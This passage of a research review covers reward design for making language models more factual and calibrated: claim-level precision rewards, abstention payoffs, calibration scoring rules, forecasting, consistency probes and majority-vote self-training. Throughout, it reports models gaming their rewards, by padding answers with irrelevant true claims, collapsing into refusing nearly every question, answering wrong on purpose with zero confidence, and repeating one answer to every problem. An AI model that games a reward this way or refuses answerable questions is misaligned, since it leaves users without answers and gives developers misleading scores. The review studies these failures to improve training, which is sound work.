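A paragraph that gave the 2020 poverty rate as 13.2% would lose credit for that claim, because a search would find the official figure of 11.4%. The reward therefore depends on what the search returns. The original software took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training, so Chen and colleagues ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

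The obvious reward is precision, F/T, but a model can reach perfect precision by making one safe claim and stopping. Chen and colleagues add guards against short and irrelevant answers:

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

The second term rewards detail. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the one the untrained model gave, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The 1 added to the denominator under F avoids division by zero, but it also gives a small bonus for length. One true claim earns 0.5, while fifty earn 0.98.

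The reward includes J because true claims can be irrelevant. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were hard to find, and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. If such an answer made eight claims about Wildes, four of them supported, the first term would be 4/9, or 0.44. Adding twelve true claims about immigration law would raise it to 16/21, or 0.76.

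Chen and colleagues trained a separate model on each version of the reward. These are averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging which answers were better overall:

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
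| Precision and J (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the most accurate claims gave the least useful answers. Its answers turned out to include general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. A bonus of only 0.1 for J corrected this on average. Such a small bonus can be enough because filler earns little once an answer already contains many supported claims. Adding five true claims to an answer with 30 supported out of 40 raises the first term by only 0.03. The incentive to add filler is greatest on obscure subjects, where the model can make few relevant claims.

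The main model was trained with precision and J, and its unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer while its supported claims rose by 5.5. It probably already knew the extra facts rather than learning them from the reward, since training covered about 4,000 invented prompts and the model received one number per answer and never saw the search results. It likely learned to choose facts it knew over doubtful claims, so the reward mostly removed false claims.

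Chen and colleagues judged human checking too expensive, so no person checked any of these answers. The final scores come from the same method as the reward, but different models did the splitting and labelling.

### Five methods on one test

Other teams had reported similar gains, but each used its own models, questions and judges, so nobody could tell which method worked best or whether any worked outside its original setup. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five of these methods. FLAME trains on a fixed set of answers, ranked mainly by how well evidence supports them. FactAlign also sorts answers by factual support, but it periodically collects new ones from the model being trained. KnowRL and FAITH reward short answers and give credit for admitting ignorance. The fifth method, here called FactGRPO, is from Chen and colleagues.

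Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in its original setting, where none reproduced fully. They then trained all five on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on 495 requests for biographies, 253 other requests for facts, the first 1,000 questions of a difficult short-answer test called SimpleQA, and TruthfulQA. The table gives part of the results:

| Method | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, declined | TruthfulQA, right | Biographies, claims supported | Supported claims per biography |
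|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

No method produced a substantial gain. The model trained with FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it learned to answer almost everything in a word or two, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The model trained with FactGRPO got 18 more SimpleQA questions right than the untrained model, but it also gave about 380 more wrong answers because it declined far less often.

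The rewards didn't cause most of this. Every method except FactAlign first trains the model to imitate sample answers. After that supervised stage alone, FAITH already wrote three-word biographies and FactGRPO already declined only 41.6% of SimpleQA questions, and the reward stage that followed barely changed the test results.

Amatya and colleagues also conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity instead of factuality. About two fifths of the long responses, from every method that wrote at length, contained filler (true but irrelevant claims), and FactGRPO's reward rose with the amount of filler. When the researchers scored every method's answers with every method's reward, FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own. KnowRL's reward combines scores for format, for a verdict on the answer and for factual support. On long answers only the verdict is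 informative, because the answers lack the tags needed for the format score, and the factual score relies on looking up Wikipedia pages by title, but ordinary questions don't come with a title. FAITH's training favours short answers.

The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for the rewards than for the trained models. Removing the irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by about 7 points for the untrained model and about 4 for FactGRPO, so training had not increased the filler on that task. On the other requests, precision fell by about 13 points for the untrained model and 15 for FactGRPO. The loophole exists, but the model barely learned to exploit it in this run. The run lasted 400 steps, roughly a tenth of the original, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and ended with almost the same reward as it began with, so it can't refute the gains that Chen and colleagues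 report from full training. Their comparison of rewards is better evidence that a model with enough training does use irrelevant claims to raise its reward.

The scoring was also fragile. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. A true claim counts as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it, so this reward discourages true but poorly documented statements along with false ones. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The filter for irrelevant claims was right on only 55% of the claims it removed, so there is probably less filler than the figure of two fifths of responses suggests.

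In its original setting, FactAlign's released model did improve on the model it started from, making 12.0 unsupported claims per answer instead of 14.7, and 32.4 supported ones instead of 30.5. As in Chen and colleagues' result, false claims fell with little sign of new knowledge.

### When refusing earns more than trying

KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. An answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which is more than the +1 for declining only if p is above 2/3. A model that maximizes this reward should therefore decline nearly all hard questions.

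In four of the first runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing 97–100% of questions, and the average response shrank from 344 to 89 tokens. Fixing a bug that had cut off part of the text used by another term of the reward didn't prevent the collapse. They prevented it by adding a supervised stage first and then training at a tenth of the learning rate in the released code. Neither change was enough alone, but with both, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

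This repair stops the collapse but leaves the incentive for it in place. The repaired run ended with an average reward of about −0.64, far less than the model could have received by refusing every question. The supervised stage had already cut refusals on a sample of questions from 22.7% to 3.7%, so the model probably refused too rarely for training to reinforce refusing. A longer run might still have reinforced it.

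KnowRL's published model shows how a higher score can hide the same behaviour. Its reported accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, and Amatya and colleagues measured a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But this accuracy counts only the questions a model answers. On their 500 questions, the starting model answered 449 and got 9 right, while the trained model answered 35 and got 2 right. The score nearly tripled even though the trained model gave seven fewer correct answers, and almost all the answers it still gave were wrong.

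### A neutral score for "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use rewards that encourage more caution: +1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold rule derived earlier, answering has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others, with and without documents from a search. For comparison, they trained models with a two-level reward that gives −1 for anything but a right answer.

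These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the four sets:

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents: untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Without documents: two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Without documents: three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents: untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents: two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
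| With documents: three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model answered without documents, training with the two-level reward replaced about 15 abstentions per hundred questions with about 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Training with the three-level reward made the model abstain more, mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It gave about 33 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only one fewer right answer, which raised the share of its answers that were right from 38% to 60%.

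With documents, the share of right answers also rose, from 37.7% to 44.4%, apparently because the model had become better at using the text it was given. Per hundred questions, it still gave about 8 fewer right answers than the model trained with the two-level reward, but it also gave 29 fewer wrong ones. The other model in the experiment, Qwen2.5 7B, became no more accurate with documents under the three-level reward, but its wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%.

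Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for an abstention. On their main test, the model declined 15.4% of questions at −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at +0.5. Wrong answers fell in the same order, from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. They conclude that 0 gives the best balance, but they measure truthfulness as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 for abstaining trains the model to maximize. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained at +0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained at 0 scores 49.2. The experiment therefore shows that the reward for abstaining controls how cautious the model is, but it doesn't settle which reward is best, because that depends on how much harm an error does.

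They also tested a reward that took account of what the model knew. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and labeled the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. Giving +1 for abstaining on those questions gave slightly worse results than the plain three-level reward. They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge, or its ability to retrieve it, changes during training.

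### What the payoff does to a model that can't judge itself

A small change in the payoff can have a large effect. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" to the four options. They kept +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers and varied the payoff for abstaining, a. Answering pays when p − (1 − p) is more than a, or in other words when p is above (1 + a)/2:

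| Payoff for abstaining | Answer if confidence is above | Granite 2B: right, wrong, no answer | Qwen3 4B: right, wrong, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41% |

Granite got 46.8% of these questions right before training. If it could not distinguish those questions from the rest, its best policy would be to answer everything when the threshold was below 46.8% and nothing when it was above. Its behaviour was close to this, with abstention rising from 7% to 78% as the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. But it could distinguish them a little, since at a payoff of 0 it still answered 21 of every hundred questions and got 15 of those right.

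Qwen changed more gradually, as a model should if it can tell easy questions from hard ones. At +0.3 it answered 58% of the questions and got 82% of those right. But compared with the untrained model given the same "I don't know" option, it gave about 17 fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. The tests used only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

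On mathematics problems without answer options, training with the reward alone did not teach the model to abstain. Before training, the Granite model wrote "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. With eight answers sampled per question, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention that training could reinforce. Training did raise the share of right answers from 46% to 66%.

Jha and colleagues then taught Granite to abstain by supervised training, with "I don't know" as the target answer for a random 30% of questions, before applying the reward. The model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, and its wrong answers fell to 26%, about half the untrained model's rate. They count this as a success, but it compares poorly with using the reward alone, which gave 66% right answers and 34% wrong, against 35% and 26% here. The payoff for abstaining was also lower here (−0.5 instead of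 −0.25), but that should have encouraged more answers. A model can't learn where its knowledge ends from labels assigned at random, and here they removed about four right answers for every wrong one.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Under all these payoffs, a model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure earn the same for the same answer. The reward that Damani and colleagues proposed, correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, distinguishes them. They compared it with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs among several irrelevant ones. In a third of the questions they removed one of the needed paragraphs, and in another third both, so that the model would often lack the evidence. They started from Qwen2.5 7B, used no KL penalty, and tested the results on six unfamiliar sets of questions as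 well:

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Unfamiliar questions: accuracy | Unfamiliar questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model learned to answer questions, but it reported near certainty every time, which explains its calibration errors in the table. A model that always reports 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.37 if it were right 63% of the time, and 0.46 at the 53.9% accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Both match the table. A further measure confirms that the RLVR model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

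The confidence reward removed most of that error but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points. A model could achieve part of this improvement without knowing which of its answers were right. If it had 62.1% accuracy and reported 62.1% confidence every time, it would have no calibration error, and its average squared error would be about 0.24. The trained model's average squared error was 0.21, against 0.37 for RLVR. The trained model also tended to report more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it had given the right one higher confidence 69% of the time, and it did almost as well on unfamiliar questions.

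Damani and colleagues had also prompted the model to reflect on its uncertainty before giving a number, so they tested whether the reward or the prompt had improved calibration. Adding that instruction to the RLVR model lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model trained on confidence raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward. The separate confidence model in the table, trained afterwards to predict whether RLVR's answers were right, achieved nearly the same result but required running two large models.

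An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in the answers that contradicted each other. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA, as they should be, but often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar questions.

This method doesn't teach the model new facts and, unlike rewards for abstaining, doesn't train it to withhold answers. Wrong answers remain about as common as under RLVR, but they come with a confidence score that readers can use to give them less weight.

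### Scoring rules that teach failure

In theory, a reward for calibration alone favours deliberately wrong answers, because an answer that is certain to be wrong is perfectly calibrated when given with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues had seen this only on a toy task, but Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found it on ordinary question sets in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with a range of rewards on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. With the Brier score or the logarithmic rule alone, accuracy fell to about zero on all four, and the model often wrote only "Unknown" and reported a confidence of 0.

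Adding credit for right answers helps only if the credit is large enough. Suppose a right answer earns 1 but the squared error counts double. An honest attempt then earns on average

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. Deliberate failure earns 0, so the model does better by failing on any question it would probably get wrong. With the logarithmic rule and the same credit, the dividing line is at about 65%. Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed, which makes the questions harder:

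| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As predicted, the double penalty reduced the number of right answers most on hard questions, by more than half, compared with about a sixth on easy ones. The version that Damani and colleagues use barely reduced it.

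The theory predicts when failure earns more reward, but not whether a model will learn to fail during training. On one set of mathematics problems, the double penalty reduced accuracy to zero, even on easy problems that the model could solve more than half the time. On the other set it had no visible effect, even on hard problems that the model got right less than a third of the time. A safe reward can also lower accuracy for other reasons. One of the mixtures that Tan and colleagues proved safe reduced accuracy on the easy problems of the first set from 53% to 33%.

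Whether this behaviour is a fault depends partly on what the developer wants. The reward with the double penalty favours giving up below 50% confidence, as does the three-level reward of Wei and colleagues, and "Unknown, 0% confident" is an honest reply. It becomes a fault when the developer wants the model's best guess with a suitable warning, or when the model gives up on questions it could have answered, as it did with the easy mathematics problems. A false answer labelled 0% would be worse than giving up for a reader who overlooks the label.

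### Forecasts that events will score

All the rewards described so far rely on an answer key or on search results, and either can repeat a popular error. Forecasting avoids this because the answer doesn't exist yet when the model responds, which also means the model can't have memorised it. Suppose a developer asks a model in June how likely the next official poverty rate is to be above 11%. When the statistical agency publishes the figure, a program can score the forecast with a proper scoring rule, without relying on a rater's taste. Turtel and colleagues (2025) used the outcomes of events in this way to train a forecasting model.

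A scoring rule is safer in forecasting than in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, where the model chose an answer and then stated the probability that it was right. That model could pick an answer that was sure to be wrong. In forecasting, the developer fixes the event and the model supplies only a probability. The model cannot swap the poverty rate for something easier to predict, so the Brier score alone is enough.

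The first of two remaining difficulties is noise. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the average Brier penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.25 for a forecast of 90%. But the overconfident forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. One outcome can't show which forecast was right, so the reward has to average over many events, and real events arrive slowly. A developer can speed this up by using past events that happened after the model's pretraining text ended. Any documents the model consults must then predate the event so that they don't reveal the result.

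The second difficulty comes from the training algorithm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) report in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO makes models overconfident when outcomes are partly a matter of chance. The cause is the step that divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Take events that happen 80% of the time, and suppose the model's forecasts for each one vary slightly around 80%. If the event happens, the higher forecasts in the group score better, and the upward push is proportional to their distance from 100%, which is 0.2. If it doesn't happen, the lower forecasts score better, and the downward push is proportional to 0.8. On average the two cancel:

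0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

and the model stays at 80%, where it should be. But the standard deviation of the rewards is also proportional to 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Dividing by it makes both pushes the same size. The average is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 upwards, and the forecasts drift towards 100%. The same happens at any true probability above 50%, while below 50% they drift towards 0. Leaving out the division, as Tan and colleagues did in their runs, removes this bias.

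A yes-or-no outcome contains very little information about the world, so training on forecasts mainly teaches the model how much weight to give the evidence it already has. This training also can't be used for claims that no future event will settle. For example, next year's official poverty rate will be published on a known date, but no publication will settle how much of the change in the rate was due to wages and how much to government payments.

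## Training experiments with rewards for consistency

A developer can check whether a model's answers contradict each other even when no answer key, document or future event can settle a claim. If a model tells one user that wages explain most of the fall in poverty and tells another that government payments do, anyone who compares the replies can see that at least one is wrong.

### Why separate scores miss contradictions

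Suppose a developer asks a model in one conversation whether the 2020 poverty rate was above 12%, and in another whether it was 12% or below. The raters can't check the answers, so "yes" and "no" each earn half a point on either question. The model earns one point in total whatever it answers, even if it contradicts itself by answering "yes" to both.

Scoring each answer separately can also favour contradictions. Suppose the first user believes the rate was high and asks whether it was high, while the second believes it was low and asks whether it was low. Each gives 0.8 points for agreement and 0.2 for disagreement. A model that answers "yes" to both questions earns 1.6 points, while either consistent pair of answers earns 1.

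Scoring answers against a key penalises contradictions indirectly, because at least one of two incompatible answers fails to match the key. Without a key, the reward has to depend on both answers together. For example, the reward could be 1 if exactly one answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise.

### A set of claims and its opposite

This reward rules out two of the four possible pairs, but it treats the other two alike:

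| Above 12%? | 12% or below? | Total of separate scores | Reward for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Since the rate was 11.4%, both answers in the last row are right and both answers in the row above it are wrong. Adding more questions of this kind doesn't help, because ten such pairs on unrelated subjects leave 1,024 consistent sets of answers, including one that is entirely right and one that is entirely wrong.

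Some rules of logic break this symmetry. The claim "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. Reversing all three labels would make "A and B" true while A is false, which is impossible. Such rules exclude a complete reversal, but a model could still give a false account without contradicting itself, such as one in which the poverty rate was 13.2%.

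### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to look for truth inside a model. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), leaves the model unchanged and trains a probe on its internal activity. They wrote each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activity each version produced. They then subtracted the average for all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and did the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe couldn't just detect the final word.

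The probe gives a probability p⁺ that the "yes" version is true and a probability p⁻ that the "no" version is true. Training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Setting every probability to 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term pushes one of the two towards zero. The first term is still needed because setting both probabilities to zero would minimize the second.

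If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which side means "true". Burns and colleagues point this out and suggest that conjunctions could resolve the ambiguity. In their tests, they reported the accuracy of whichever interpretation scored higher.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's activity still contained information that its answers no longer reflected.

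Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this kind of consistency isn't specific to truth. A probe can achieve it by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether the question contains the letter z. If the probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with a z, and does the reverse for the rest, both terms of the loss are zero, the lowest possible value. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a simple probe can represent the feature or that training would find it.

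Their experiments show that training can find such features. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, which the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

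Farquhar and colleagues designed these prompts to make the distraction prominent, so the results don't show how often CCS fails on ordinary text. But whether a statement is commonly believed is also a yes-or-no feature, and it may be prominent in a model trained on what people write. The consistency loss may not have contributed much to the original results. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that a standard method, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and doesn't use that loss, is about 97–98% as effective as CCS.

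### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement, that a pretrained model should be able to predict each label from the others. They illustrate it with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each.

Only one claim in each pair can be true, so there are four logically consistent ways to label the two pairs. Two of these approve of either lying or hacking but not both, and the model predicts these mixed labels poorly. The other two are the sensible labelling, which disapproves of both, and its opposite, which approves of both. Both are equally consistent, but the model gives the sensible one a higher probability because of what it learned about harmlessness in earlier training.

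Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels with a high score

U = α · P − I

P is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each label when it sees all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, assigns the label with the highest probability under the model given the rest, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks. For example, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers U by 5 at the first step, but only about a 1% chance after 2,000 steps. Allowing some bad changes early on helps the search escape poor labellings.

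Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources:

| Task | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA answers: true or false | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| School mathematics solutions: right or wrong | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| More helpful and harmless of two replies | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
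| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested | 79.7% |

On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time. When Wen and colleagues asked the pretrained models directly, accuracy on the first three tasks was often no better than chance. The TruthfulQA result therefore suggests that a model can contain the information needed to recognise misconceptions without using it in its answers. However, TruthfulQA had been public for years before these Llama models appeared, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the models' training text included its answers.

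Logical consistency contributed less than the method's name suggests, and Wen and colleagues credit most of the method's success to mutual predictability. Removing the check for contradictions made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but on the comparisons of replies, the search then almost always gave every example the same label. Starting from entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. A score that rated a labelling and its opposite equally could not explain that result.

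ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. To show this, Wen and colleagues counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, then used ICM to pick the better poem in each pair. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem did not include that preference.

They also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These scores came from another reward model, so they don't measure whether the answers were true.

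### When a majority vote is informative

A simpler way to reward consistency is by majority vote among the model's own answers to a question. Suppose the question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. With 15 attempts, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(15, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(15 − k), summed over k from 8 to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 15 attempts. At p = 0.6, the majority is right 79% of the time, and with 101 attempts this rises to 98%. At p = 0.4, the figures are 21% and 2%. More votes make the outcome more certain, but they help only if the model already leans towards the truth.

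This has to hold for each question. A model with 60% accuracy overall may always get the same 60 questions out of 100 right and the other 40 wrong, in which case voting changes nothing.

With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. A right answer that appears 40% of the time wins if the rest are spread over a dozen wrong answers, but loses if the other 60% are all the same wrong answer. Voting therefore works better against arithmetic slips, which tend to produce different wrong numbers, than against misconceptions, which tend to produce the same wrong answer.

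Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. One is chance variation in a limited number of attempts, which more sampling reduces. The other is a wrong answer that the model favours overall, which they conclude a developer usually can't identify without outside information. Training then strengthens whichever answer the model favours. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, rewarding agreement with the model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether it is right or wrong.

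### Training on the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models in this way on the test questions themselves, without using the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers, and a program gave 1 to those that matched the most common result and 0 to the rest. These are some of the changes in accuracy on three mathematics tests and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

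| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Part of the first model's gain on MATH-500 may not have come from voting, since random rewards also improved its score. But Llama 3.1 8B gained 15 points on the same test, and Llama models benefited little from random rewards. On GPQA, which offers four options per question, the first two models scored not far above guessing before training, so their votes contained little information about the correct answers.

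At the start of training, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the AIME 2024 questions. Zuo and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. Even when the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and so correctly earn 0.

That percentage overstates how much a model can learn from the reward. Suppose 10 of the 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 6 are right, and the other 48 are wrong in different ways. The reward is correct for those 48, or 75% of the answers, but it reinforces only the 10 that share the wrong number. Improvement has to come from questions where the most common answer is right and from skills that carry over to other questions.

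Models trained on one mathematics test also improved on others, which is evidence of such carry-over. After training, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority vote before training, so it had done more than adopt its original majority answers. When Zuo and colleagues trained this model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gain to a lack of prior knowledge.

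### How agreement replaced correctness

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward on larger sets of problems and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, its best accuracy roughly matched what training with an answer key achieved.

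The third set had 17,398 harder problems. With this set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the accuracy reached with the answer key, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem.

This behaviour earns the maximum reward of 1, because if all 32 answers to a problem are "1", each of them matches the majority. Solving the problem correctly every time earns no more and is harder to learn. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't prevent the collapse.

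A model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not collapse in this way. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that its answers to each problem soon all agreed, so the rewards no longer differed and training had no further effect. With a large training set, the model keeps meeting problems on which its answers still differ, and it can remove all those differences at once by giving the same answer to every problem. This may also explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, saw stable improvement.

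Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Correct answers for 1% of the training problems were enough to show when accuracy had peaked.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority answers from the untrained model and kept them throughout. Training became stable and about as effective.
- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of the problems on which the model agreed with itself most often, which delayed the collapse.

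Fixed labels work because they don't change when the model's answers change, so the model can no longer earn a high reward by giving the same answer to every question. They can still teach the model the wrong answers it favoured before training. Early stopping requires some correct answers from outside the model.

Later experiments found similar failures. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable during long training on majority votes. A reward for the model's own certainty made even that model collapse after about 200 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a less destructive collapse under majority voting, in which the reasoning stayed largely intact but the model's answers agreed on a wrong result. Performance on programming and general knowledge hardly changed, so tests in those subjects could miss the problem.

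### Consistency with supplied evidence

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for agreeing with documents instead of with its own other answers. In the main experiment, the model reads a hospital patient's record and gives ranked diagnoses of heart disease with reasons. For each part of the evidence, a separate language model, which stays fixed, estimates the probability that the evidence supports the reasoning and the probability that it contradicts the reasoning. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives each part a score between −1 and 1, and the grounding score is the one furthest from zero.

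The full reward gives up to 2 points for grounding, up to 1 for matching the recorded diagnoses and 1 for a valid format. The table compares versions of Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 new cases. F1 covers the top three diagnoses, and average support is the mean grounding score across all the evidence, multiplied by 100.

| Training | F1 | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| Support only | 38.7 | 62.4 |
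| Correctness and format | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Correctness, format and support | 54.5 | 77.0 |

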